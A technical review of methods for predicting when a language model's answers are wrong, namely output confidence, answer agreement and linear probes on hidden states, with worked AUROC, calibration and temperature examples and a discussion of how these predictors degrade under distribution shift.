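# Predicting language model errors from non-causal features, and why the predictions fail under distribution shift

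## The problem of predicting when a model is wrong

A large language model's answers usually read just as fluently when they are wrong. Correctness prediction is the task of estimating whether a particular output is right without access to the right answer. Error prediction is the same task, except that it estimates whether the output is wrong. A correctness predictor computes a score from something measurable about the model's run, such as the probability the model gave to its answer. The predictor is useful if right outputs tend to score higher than wrong ones.

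The problem of predicting when a model is wrong predates today's language models. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, described it for systems that classify images, text and speech. They distinguished it from out-of-distribution detection, the task of determining whether an input comes from a different source than the training data. The two problems differ because a model can get an unusual input right and an ordinary one wrong.

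Such a score is mainly useful for deciding which answers to check. Wang (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, measured this benefit with questions about company filings. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, got about 30% of them wrong. A reviewer with time to check a fifth of its answers would find 20% of the errors by picking at random, 37% by picking the answers the model rated least likely to be true when asked, and 45% by picking the answers that a small classifier on the model's internal state marked as most suspect. With the classifier, roughly two in three of the checked answers would be wrong, which is a good use of the reviewer's time, but the reviewer would still miss more than half of the errors.

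The same logic applies when the checker is a machine. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, point out that testing a program requires a working environment and a test suite, and that having a model reason at length about the program uses many extra tokens. They want to choose which programs get these checks using a score that takes little compute, and they don't intend the score to replace the checks. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend not only on the chance of error but also on how much harm the error would do, what the review costs and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. Setting priorities this way still requires an estimate of the chance of error.

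### What a predictor can read

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary being the next one. A simple rule then picks a token, such as the most probable one or a random draw weighted by probability, and adds it to the text. The step then repeats. If the model answers "Paris" and gave that token a probability of 0.93, then 0.93 is a candidate score for predicting whether the answer is correct. Scores of this kind are called output confidence.

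A language model computes its output probabilities by passing the text through a stack of layers. At every token position, each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces a revised list, called a hidden state. In Wang's three models, each hidden state has 3,584 or 4,096 entries. Anyone who runs a model on their own machines can record its hidden states, but a customer who uses it through a company's interface generally cannot and has only the output to work with.

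A single entry of a hidden state seldom means much by itself, so researchers combine all of them with a linear classifier. It multiplies each entry by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

p(correct) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the hidden state, w the list of weights and b a constant. The fitting procedure chooses w and b so that p is high for outputs known to be right and low for outputs known to be wrong. This places a flat boundary through the space of hidden states, meant to separate right outputs from wrong ones. A classifier fitted this way is called a correctness probe. It takes almost no extra compute to run, because the model computes the hidden states anyway.

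### What AUROC measures and what it hides

Most work on predicting model errors reports one number, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the predictor scores a randomly chosen correct output above a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

Suppose a model gives five answers. The three correct ones score 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60, and the two wrong ones score 0.70 and 0.40. The correct answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, all except 0.60 and 0.70, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUROC is the same if we flip the sign of every score and measure how well the scores rank errors first.

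AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A badly calibrated score can therefore have a high AUROC, as *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes. A predictor that gives 0.99 to every right answer and 0.98 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1.0, but a user who took 0.98 to mean "almost certainly right" would be wrong every time.

The more serious omission is the base rate, meaning how common errors are to begin with. Take a detector that flags 80% of wrong outputs and also, by mistake, 20% of correct ones. If it gives nothing but a yes or a no, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.80 whatever the error rate. Its alarms are another matter. Per 1,000 outputs:

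| Share of outputs that are wrong | Errors flagged | Correct outputs flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| 20% | 160 | 160 | 50% |
| 4% | 32 | 192 | 14% |

In the last row, six alarms in seven are false, and that case is realistic. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, a task on which it was right 96% of the time. They tested their predictors on sets with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, as in the first row. This is a sensible way to compare predictors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which deals with errors in models' use of software tools, uses AUROC for a similar purpose, because it allows comparison between models with different error rates. But an AUROC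 from a balanced test gives little indication of how many false alarms a user would get.

Gupta and Buscaldi (2026), in *External Observers May See More Clearly*, tried to detect the exact token at which a small model's text turns into fabrication. Such tokens made up 2.4% of the test set. Their simplest detector had a high AUROC (0.900) but found only 39% of these tokens, and 68% of its alarms were false.

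Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of errors caught. A second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), averages precision over all levels of recall. A random detector's AUPR is about equal to the base rate, so AUPR, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel report both measures, and the two can rank the same results in opposite order. On handwritten digits, where their classifier erred 1.7% of the time, the AUROC was 0.97 and the AUPR for errors was 0.48. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs with an error rate of 21%, the AUROC was lower, at 0.87, and the AUPR was higher, at 0.62. AUROC measures how well the score separates errors from correct predictions, while AUPR better reflects how useful the score would be to someone looking for errors.

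### What counts as a shift

Researchers usually test a predictor in distribution, meaning that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs used to fit it. They fit the predictor on one part of a dataset and test it on another. The result can overstate how well the predictor works even on inputs from that source. One of Wang's datasets has several questions about each document, and Wang found that splitting questions about the same document between the two parts raises the AUROC by up to 0.03.

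Inputs seldom stay the same once a predictor is in use. People phrase things differently, write in other languages, or bring new kinds of documents. Such a change between fitting and use is a distribution shift. The shift is relative to the data used to fit the predictor. Japanese prompts are therefore a shift for a probe fitted only on English prompts, however much Japanese was in the language model's own training data.

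Huang and colleagues have a more exact definition. They treat a task as a function from a few input variables to an answer. In the task with 96% accuracy, called PriceTag, the variables are a lower bound, an upper bound and the price of an item, and the right answer is yes exactly when

lower bound < price < upper bound.

The rest of the prompt, such as the wording, spelling and currency sign, is background that plays no role in solving the task correctly. One shift replaced the dollar sign with another currency's, and another added typos and stray symbols to the question. Both left the comparison of numbers unchanged. The model's accuracy fell from 96% to 91% with the new currency sign and to 80% with the typos.

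They define shift relative to the task's mechanism rather than the model's training data. One reason is that outsiders often have no access to the training data. Even with access, it would be hard to say how far a new prompt is from that data, since nobody knows which features of the prompt the model uses. The definition also lets them attribute any loss of accuracy to something irrelevant in the model's computation, because changing the currency sign would not affect a model that solved PriceTag systematically. Likewise, a change in the task cannot explain why a predictor fails on the altered prompts.

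Two details of the method limit what such tests can establish. Some of the shifts alter the input variables and not just the background. In a task about picking out a name, for example, Chinese names replace common American ones. Huang and colleagues also deliberately looked for changes that lower the model's accuracy, so their tests don't represent the average change a user might make.

Others use "distribution shift" more loosely. Campos and colleagues fit predictors on a benchmark of algorithmic puzzles and test them on a benchmark of practical programming tasks that call software libraries, so the task itself changes. This report counts both kinds of change as distribution shift, but they are not equally difficult for a predictor. A method that still works when a currency sign changes may fail on a new kind of task.

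Distribution shift also changes the base rate of errors. If the model's accuracy drops from 96% to 80%, the detector in the table moves from the last row to the middle one, provided its two rates stay the same. Whether they do is an open question that we can't settle with an AUROC measured in distribution.

### How a feature is chosen and what it does

Huang and colleagues sort predictors into three families by the features they use. The first uses output probabilities. The second uses what they call internal causal-agnostic features, which are hidden states that a researcher picks by rule of thumb, typically at the last token of the prompt or in the last layer, without knowing what the model does with them. The third uses internal causal features, which must first pass a test.

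Researchers can test whether a feature is causal by intervening on it. Suppose that in PriceTag some part of the hidden state carries the result of comparing the price with the lower bound. A researcher takes a run in which the price is inside the range and the model answers yes, and overwrites that part with the same part from a run in which the price was too low. If the answer changes to no, and does so across many such pairs, the researcher has grounds to treat that part of the hidden state as a causal feature. Huang and colleagues report that predictors built on causal features perform best under distribution shift, so it matters whether a feature is causal.

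Campos and colleagues add a fourth family, agreement among several answers to the same question. They reason that a model that can solve a problem will solve it in much the same way each time.

Huang and colleagues use "causal-agnostic" only for internal features. This report also uses it for output confidence, because a researcher can use confidence as a score without finding out how the model arrived at its probabilities. The term applies even though confidence is close to the answer, since the model's output is drawn from those probabilities.

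The term "causal-agnostic" describes only how someone chose a feature, so a causal-agnostic feature can turn out to be causal by coincidence. In the study by Huang and colleagues, this happened on two of the five tasks, a multiple-choice exam and a test in which the model must feign ignorance of the Harry Potter books. In both, the causal feature was at the last token of the prompt, where researchers would have put the probe by habit.

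The components a probe relies on and those that affect the model's answer usually overlap only partly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split the hidden state of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into about 16,000 components and ranked them by how closely each lined up with a truthfulness probe, then by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to each. The top components on the two lists overlapped by only about 12%, though that is far more than chance would give. Removing components that ranked high on both lists changed the model's answer on 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many were removed. Removing those that ranked high only for the probe had a smaller effect, changing about 6% of answers, compared with 1% for random components. In repeats on resampled data, the gap between the shared and probe-only components was narrower, at 10.5% against 5.9%,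 but the order was the same every time.

This would not surprise researchers who study the insides of neural networks. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, recount how studies between 2016 and 2019 used probes to catalogue a wealth of information present in models, and they caution that drawing conclusions from its presence still takes care. A feature can also affect a model's answer and still be a poor basis for a probe. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, interventions at the objects' positions changed the model's answer, although a probe could recover little about the count from those positions. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the same positions, but interventions there no longer affected the answer.

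## Output confidence as a predictor of errors

Output confidence takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes token probabilities when it generates text. But anyone using it to predict errors must choose which tokens to count, how to combine their probabilities, and what temperature to use. People usually make these choices using one set of inputs, and a choice that works there can fail on another.

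### From token probabilities to one score

Before each token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = e^(z_i / T) / Σ_j e^(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of token i, the sum is over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, which is 1 by default.

An answer of more than one token needs some way of combining probabilities. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole text, but this punishes long answers: ten tokens with a probability of 0.9 each come to 0.35. Huang and colleagues average the logarithms instead:

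score = (1 / |S|) × Σ log c_i, summed over the tokens in S

S is the set of tokens included in the score, |S| is the number of tokens in S, and c_i is the probability the model gave to token i of its output. Ten tokens at 0.9 each get the same score as a single token at 0.9.

The simplest choice for S is the first n tokens of the output, and the alternative is only the tokens that carry the answer. Suppose a model correctly answers one question with "It is Paris" and incorrectly answers another with "It is Almaty". The last two columns show the score converted back into a probability.

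| Output | "It" | "is" | City | All three tokens | City only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is Paris | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| It is Almaty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Over all three tokens, the shaky answer gets the higher confidence score. The model was nearly certain about Paris, but it could easily have started that sentence with another word, and this uncertainty about wording lowers the score.

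Confidence in the answer tokens alone can fail to predict errors. In PriceTag, where the model judges whether a price lies within a range, it may write a good deal before giving its verdict. Huang and colleagues tried many values of n on held-out data and chose 98 tokens, which gave an AUROC of 0.79 in distribution. Using only the "yes" or "no" gave 0.50, the same as guessing. A likely reason is that the preceding text has already determined the verdict, so the model gives the final word a high probability whether or not the reasoning was sound.

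Which version of the score works better can also change from one set of prompts to another. In the test where the model must feign ignorance of Harry Potter, the two versions performed about equally in distribution (0.68 for the first n tokens and 0.66 for the answer tokens), so a user could not have known from the original data which to pick. When the passages in the prompt got longer, the answer tokens did far better (0.93 against 0.63). When the wording of the prompt changed, the answer tokens fell to chance, while the first n tokens reached 0.74.

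### Why free-form answers are hard to score

A language model assigns probabilities to particular strings of text, but whether an answer is correct depends on its meaning, which many strings can share. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", which are the same answer to a question about the first president. If a model spreads 90% of its probability evenly over three wordings of the right answer, each wording gets only 30%, so a score based on the generated wording alone would understate the model's confidence in that answer. The true figure is the total probability of every text with the same meaning, but there are far too many to list. Huang and colleagues blame this problem for the fact that confidence predicts errors poorly on tasks with open-ended output.

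Kadavath and colleagues removed the model's choice of wording by labelling the options of multiple-choice questions with letters, so that each answer was a single token. The probabilities of their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, closely matched how often it was right. But when they replaced the last option with "none of the above", the model became less accurate and its probabilities matched its accuracy less closely, because it was biased against that option.

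They also scored free-form answers by having the model write an answer, read it back, and choose between "true" and "false". The score was the probability the model gave to "true". Wang's reviewer, in the example about company filings, used a score of this kind. Without worked examples in the prompt, the score stayed close to 50% for typical answers. With twenty examples it became reasonably accurate, but someone has to supply examples that suit the task.

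### Agreement among several answers

Another approach is to put the same question to the model several times and see how often it gives the same answer. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, define the self-consistency of an answer a to a prompt x as the chance that a fresh answer A′ would match it:

s(x, a) = P(A′ matches a, given x)

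The usual estimate is the fraction of k − 1 further answers that match the answer being judged. If seven of nine match, the estimate is 7/9, or 0.78. In mathematics, answers match if they give the same number. For open questions, Zollo and colleagues use a second model to check that each answer implies the other, so two wordings of the same answer count as a match.

The drawback is how much text the model has to generate. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, sampled ten outputs per prompt, and on a set of expert-level science questions the reasoning models in their test wrote over 4,000 tokens per output on average. Zollo and colleagues reduce this by sampling only two answers for each question in a calibration set and recording whether they agree. They then fit a classifier that predicts agreement from the model's last hidden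 state. One pair of answers is weak evidence about a single question, but the classifier learns the average rate of agreement from many questions. Once it is fitted, the model only has to generate one answer per question.

A model can also agree with itself and be wrong. Zollo and colleagues make the risk explicit with an inequality. Let Z be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, let S be the answer's true self-consistency, and let C be the confidence their method reports. With E for the average over answers, at any level of C:

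|E[Z | C] − C| ≤ |E[S | C] − C| + |E[Z − S | C]|

The left side is the gap between reported confidence and actual accuracy, which is the error a user cares about. The first term on the right is the error in estimating self-consistency. It shrinks as the calibration set grows, even if its questions are unlabelled, provided new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions. The second term is the gap between self-consistency and accuracy. More unlabelled data does not reduce it, and it would be large on a new kind of question where the model repeats the same mistake.

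Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, a 2026 paper on models that predict events, found that average agreement fell from 66% to 30% as the temperature rose from 0.2 to 2.0. Accuracy stayed at about 37% up to a temperature of around 1.6, so most of the fall in agreement came with no change in accuracy. A cut-off such as "check everything below 50% agreement" therefore makes sense only at the temperature for which it was chosen.

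### How temperature changes the ranking

The temperature T in the softmax formula also affects output confidence. A T above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 spreads them apart. Temperature doesn't change which token is most probable, but it can change how examples rank by confidence. It can therefore change measures like AUROC, which depend only on that ranking.

That assumption is correct for a choice between two options. The top answer's probability is then 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T)), where d is the gap between the two logits, so an input with a larger gap scores higher at every T. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) reports this pattern for two models that answered yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Rescaling the logits changed how overconfident the scores were but hardly changed the AUROC.

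With more options, temperature can change how inputs rank by confidence. Suppose that on input A the top answer has one alternative, 0.5 logits below it, and on input B it has four, each 2 logits below. All other tokens have negligible probability.

| Input | Rivals | Confidence at T = 1 | Confidence at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | One, 0.5 below | 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.622 | 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25)) = 0.562 |
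| B | Four, 2 below | 1 / (1 + 4e^(−2)) = 0.649 | 1 / (1 + 4e^(−1)) = 0.405 |

At T = 1 the model is more confident on B, and at T = 2 it is more confident on A. Raising the temperature makes weak rivals more probable, and B has four of them. The order flips at T = 1.5 / ln 4, or about 1.08, so a small increase from T = 1 is enough to change it. T = 2 gives the correct ranking if A is right and B is wrong, and T = 1 does if the reverse is true. When the score is an average over several tokens, the order can flip even if every token has only one rival.

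Temperature is therefore another parameter to fit, and its best value can change with the inputs. Huang and colleagues compared T = 1 and T = 2 on a multiple-choice exam. T = 1 was slightly better on the original questions (0.81 against 0.80), but T = 2 was better when they relabelled the options as Alfa, Bravo, Charlie and Delta (0.76 against 0.71). T = 1 was better again when they added a fifth option stating that the correct answer was A (0.77 against 0.68).

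With suitable data, tuning can help a good deal. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), which studies confidence in the meaning of an answer, found that fitting a single temperature separated right answers from wrong ones better and made the probabilities more accurate. But according to *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), a fixed model needs a different temperature for each dataset, so someone who doesn't know what kind of input is coming next can't tell which temperature to use.

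### Naming the country of a city

In one of Huang and colleagues' experiments, confidence gets worse at predicting errors in steps. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reads a short list that pairs cities with countries and has to fill in the last country. In distribution, the list contains one complete example. In the shifted versions, it contains two examples from the same country, and the last city is in a different country. The right answer depends only on the last city, not on the examples.

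They repeated this with seven countries. The table gives AUROC for the confidence scores and for counterfactual simulation. This second method copies a causal feature from the run under test into other runs and checks whether those runs then produce the expected answer.

| Country of the examples | Task accuracy | First n tokens, T = 1 | First n tokens, T = 2 | Answer tokens, T = 1 | Answer tokens, T = 2 | Counterfactual simulation |
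|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | 89% | 0.903 | 0.933 | 0.881 | 0.889 | 0.932 |
| China | 88% | 0.860 | 0.902 | 0.861 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| Italy | 87% | 0.893 | 0.911 | 0.889 | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| India | 85% | 0.876 | 0.911 | 0.877 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Zimbabwe | 82% | 0.866 | 0.898 | 0.848 | 0.827 | 0.947 |
| Panama | 78% | 0.789 | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.673 | 0.934 |
| Suriname | 72% | 0.693 | 0.739 | 0.651 | 0.504 | 0.931 |

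These figures come from the paper's appendix. For Suriname, the main table instead gives an accuracy of 78% and has two values swapped, with 0.739 for the answer tokens at T = 1 and 0.651 for the first n tokens at T = 2.

Accuracy falls by 17 points from Vietnam to Suriname, and the AUROC of the first n tokens at T = 1 falls from 0.903 to 0.693, while that of counterfactual simulation stays at about 0.93. Since the test sets are balanced, the fall in AUROC can't result from errors becoming more common. Confidence has become a worse way to distinguish correct answers from errors where the model makes the most mistakes.

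The answer-token columns also show the temperature problem on real data. T = 2 is the better setting for Vietnam, China, Italy and India, but the worse one from Zimbabwe onwards, and for Suriname it lowers the score to chance. For the first n tokens, T = 2 is better throughout, so the reversal depends on which tokens are used.

Vietnam is not the in-distribution case, so the table makes confidence look worse in one respect than it is. With the original prompt, the confidence score from the first n tokens at T = 1 had an AUROC of only 0.796. Five of the seven shifted versions have a higher AUROC, Panama's is about the same, and only Suriname's is clearly lower. A shift can therefore improve confidence as a predictor, perhaps because a second example makes the expected format clearer and removes some irrelevant doubt about wording. Counterfactual simulation is no better than the best confidence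 score when the examples come from Vietnam, but it becomes better as the model's accuracy drops.

Huang and colleagues ran the original, unshifted version of the task on other Llama models and concluded that confidence predicts errors only slightly better in larger models, but the evidence is mixed. At T = 1, the AUROC of the first n tokens was 0.80 for both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, but at T = 2 it was 0.84 for the smaller model and 0.90 for the larger. A 13-billion-parameter model scored only about 0.64, but it belongs to the older Llama 2 family, so its size may not be the reason. Confidence also became a weaker predictor under most of the shifts in their other tasks, although Campos and colleagues found it fairly stable on computer code.

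### Earlier work on calibration

Many of these difficulties came up in older research on image classifiers, which mostly concerned whether a classifier's probabilities matched how often it was right. Hendrycks and Gimpel found in 2016 that the probabilities could distinguish errors from correct answers well and still be misleading if taken literally. Their digit classifier gave an average probability of 86% to its wrong answers and 91% to its answers on random noise.

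Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, call a classifier calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence. To measure this, they sort predictions into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error, or ECE:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m and n is the total. They found modern networks badly overconfident, and they found that one number, the temperature, fixed most of it. On the CIFAR-100 photographs, the ECE of a 110-layer network fell from 16.5% to 1.3%. To find the temperature they used a held-out set of labelled images, and they assumed that these and the test images came from the same distribution.

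Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) dropped that assumption in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*. They tuned the temperature on clean photographs, then distorted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths. On CIFAR-10, an easier set with ten classes, tuning still reduced the median ECE across the distorted versions from 0.127 to 0.049. But for the worst quarter of the distortions, the ECE was 0.180 or more. On a dataset of clicks on advertisements, tuning raised the median ECE under shift from 0.097 to 0.113. Averaging the predictions of ten separately trained networks generally worked better on the photographs than tuning the temperature.

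Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that some overconfidence is unavoidable in ReLU networks, a common type of network. A ReLU unit passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. A network of these units divides its input space into regions, and within each region its logits are linear functions of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger numbers, it eventually stays within one region. From then on, the gap between the top logit and the rest almost always keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 1. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature only delays this.

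The theorem is about inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it doesn't directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a maximum. It doesn't directly apply to language models either, because they take tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, a theoretical paper from 2025, limits the theorem further by showing that a single normalisation step, which rescales the numbers inside a layer to a standard size, is enough to keep a network's outputs stable far from its training data. Language models normally have many such steps. The theorem is a good reason to distrust confidence on strange inputs in general, but it doesn't explain why confidence fell when the example cities were in Suriname.

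Kadavath and colleagues studied calibration in large language models. Their models looked very overconfident after training with human feedback, but a temperature of 2.5 largely corrected this on three different tests. They warned that heavier reinforcement learning might damage calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

They also trained a model to predict, from the question alone, whether it would answer correctly. This is a trained classifier rather than output confidence, but it had the same trouble with new tasks. When trained only on trivia questions, it had an AUROC of 0.86 on trivia and 0.61 on completing stories. Adding stories and other tasks to its training raised its AUROC on stories to 0.85. On arithmetic, the trivia-trained version ranked questions very well (AUROC 0.93), but its probabilities were far off. Its Brier score, the average squared difference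 between the predicted probability and the outcome (lower is better), was 0.194, compared with 0.042 after the broader training. A predictor that always answers 50% gets 0.25.

### Confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and they usually learn this through heavy reinforcement learning. Kadavath and colleagues had warned about this kind of training. Müller and colleagues tested up to 20 models on seven sets of questions, mostly scientific. For the multiple-choice sets, they used the probability of the final answer letter as the confidence score.

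The results differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, so the score hardly varied and was little help in judging any single answer. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept their probabilities spread out and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. Müller and colleagues hypothesize that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the training set-ups. All four model families date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

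This kind of collapse can occur even when ECE is low. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and gets 80% of them right, its ECE is zero, but the scores don't help identify the wrong 20%. Müller and colleagues therefore also plotted the full range of scores. They found that calibration was worse on multi-step mathematics and expert science than on factual recall, so a model that looks well calibrated on simple questions may not be on harder ones. Of the four methods they tried on long answers, only agreement among the sampled answers was well calibrated.

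Zollo and colleagues tested their less compute-intensive form of agreement on nine reasoning models, with questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. Using agreement to recalibrate existing scores, such as token probabilities, substantially reduced calibration error. The classifier trained on agreement also separated right answers from wrong ones better, and it was more robust to changes in the inputs between calibration and use.

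Training can also make a model's confidence more accurate. *RL-ARC* (2026) compares ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only correct answers, with two methods that also train for accurate confidence. The figures are averages over several benchmarks.

| Training | ECE, in distribution | ECE, shifted | Brier, in distribution | Brier, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only (RLVR) | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
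| Calibration as well (RLCR) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| RL-ARC | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.26 |

The first row roughly matches the results of a model that is always 100% confident. Both measures would equal that model's error rate, here about 40% in distribution and 50% after the shift. They would get worse under shift only because the model makes more mistakes at the same confidence.

The other two methods are much better, and their ECE improves slightly under shift. But their Brier scores worsen and end up above 0.25 on the new benchmarks, so by that measure a user would do better on average to ignore the model's confidence and assume 50% every time. The confidence scores might still rank answers usefully, since a method can have a poor Brier score and a good AUROC.

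*CALIBER* (2026) describes a similar attempt, which trained models of 7 and 30 billion parameters to state their confidence before and after reasoning. The models were trained on mathematics questions and tested on science and general knowledge. The method improved calibration on the new questions without pushing every score towards the same middling value, though clear errors remained. On SimpleQA, the factual questions furthest from the training data, a rival method had a lower ECE, so its scores were more reliable as probabilities. CALIBER had a higher AUROC there, which made its scores more useful for deciding which answers to check first.

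## Linear probes on hidden states

Output confidence uses only a model's final output. A correctness probe uses a hidden state from further inside the model and needs training on examples of right and wrong outputs. Those examples usually come from a single dataset, and they determine the probe's weights and, in most studies, which layer it reads.

### Fitting a probe

To build a probe, researchers run the model on questions with known answers and label each output 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Orgad, Toker and colleagues did this in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), using ten datasets with up to 10,000 training questions each. They mostly counted an output as right if the correct answer appeared in it before any wrong one. On one dataset this rule marked some correct answers wrong, so they had a language model label those outputs instead.

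They then save the hidden state of each output at one chosen token and layer. This gives N pairs of a hidden state h_i and a label y_i. The probe turns each hidden state into a probability, p_i = σ(w · h_i + b), and the fitting procedure looks for the weights w and constant b with the lowest regularised cross-entropy loss:

L(w, b) = −(1/N) Σ_i [ y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i) ] + (λ/2) ‖w‖²

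Only the first term in the square brackets counts when the output is right, and only the second when it is wrong. If the output is right and the probe gives it a probability of 0.9 of being right, the example adds −log 0.9, or 0.11, to the sum. If the probe gives it 0.1, the example adds 2.30, so confident mistakes add the most. The last part of the formula penalizes large weights, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

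Probes need the penalty because they often have more weights than training examples. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, the study of models' use of software tools, each probe had about 525 training examples, while the hidden state of a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters typically has around 4,000 entries. With more entries than examples, a flat boundary can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. Without a penalty, the weights would then grow without limit as the loss approached zero. A perfect fit to the training examples is therefore no evidence that a probe works, so researchers test probes on held-out examples.

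There is an even simpler way to get the weights. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the hidden states of the questions the model got right (μ_right) and of those it got wrong (μ_wrong), and use the line from one average to the other:

w = μ_right − μ_wrong

score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages

Training the linear probe takes under three minutes on an ordinary processor once the hidden states are available. The probe was chosen to test whether a single direction separates right answers from wrong ones, even though a more flexible classifier might predict better.

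Researchers must also decide how to handle refusals when labelling answers. Orgad and colleagues removed them from the data because they are easy to recognise as failures. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer, and found that the probe gave these questions lower scores than questions the model tried to answer and got wrong. For the models that gave such answers, some of the probe's AUROC therefore comes from predicting refusals, which a user could recognise without a probe.

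### Choosing the token and the layer

Probes commonly read the hidden state of the last prompt token. Each token's hidden state can draw on everything before it, so this is the first position with access to the whole question. But because it comes before the answer, a probe there can't distinguish between different answers to the same question. If the model answers a question five times and gets it right twice, all five answers receive the same score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues still use this position because it lets them predict a failure before the model generates any tokens.

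Researchers also often probe the last token of the output. Orgad and colleagues compared both positions with the tokens that contain the answer, such as "Hartford" in a long sentence about the capital of Connecticut. The table gives AUROC for Mistral-7b-instruct on trivia, mathematics, and a test of gender bias in which the model must identify which of two people a pronoun refers to. The first row uses the lowest logit among the answer tokens, a measure closely related to output confidence, instead of a probe.

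| What the predictor reads | Trivia | Pronouns | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit among the answer tokens | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| Hidden state at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Hidden state at the last token of the output | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Hidden state at the last answer token | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

On trivia and mathematics, probes at the two usual positions were about as good as the logit score, which needs no training. Probes at the answer token were much better on all three tasks.

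Using the answer token requires finding it. Orgad and colleagues searched each output for the known right answer where they could and otherwise asked a language model to pick out the answer. A user who doesn't know the right answer would need the language model every time. This seems feasible, since in a trial with 1,000 trivia questions, four models extracted the answers from 95 to 99% of their own outputs.

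A probe at the answer token can also compare several answers to the same question. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question and kept the one the probe scored highest, which raised accuracy on all three tasks. The gain reached 30 to 40 points for some groups of questions on which the model showed no preference for the right answer.

Researchers usually choose a layer by fitting a probe on each of several layers and keeping the layer whose probe does best on held-out examples. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions for this and scored each layer by three-fold cross-validation. They tried every second layer in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and every fourth in larger ones. Probes on early layers did poorly, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end of the model.

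Held-out examples from the same dataset show whether a probe has merely memorised its training data, but not whether the chosen layer, or the direction the probe found there, will be useful on another dataset.

### True statements, negations and a model's own sentences

An early experiment showed that the best layer to probe can change with the data. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, gave language models 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They then trained a small neural network with three hidden layers to identify the true statements from the models' hidden states. This classifier was not linear, and at first it was not used to judge the model's own output, but most later work on correctness probes builds on the same idea.

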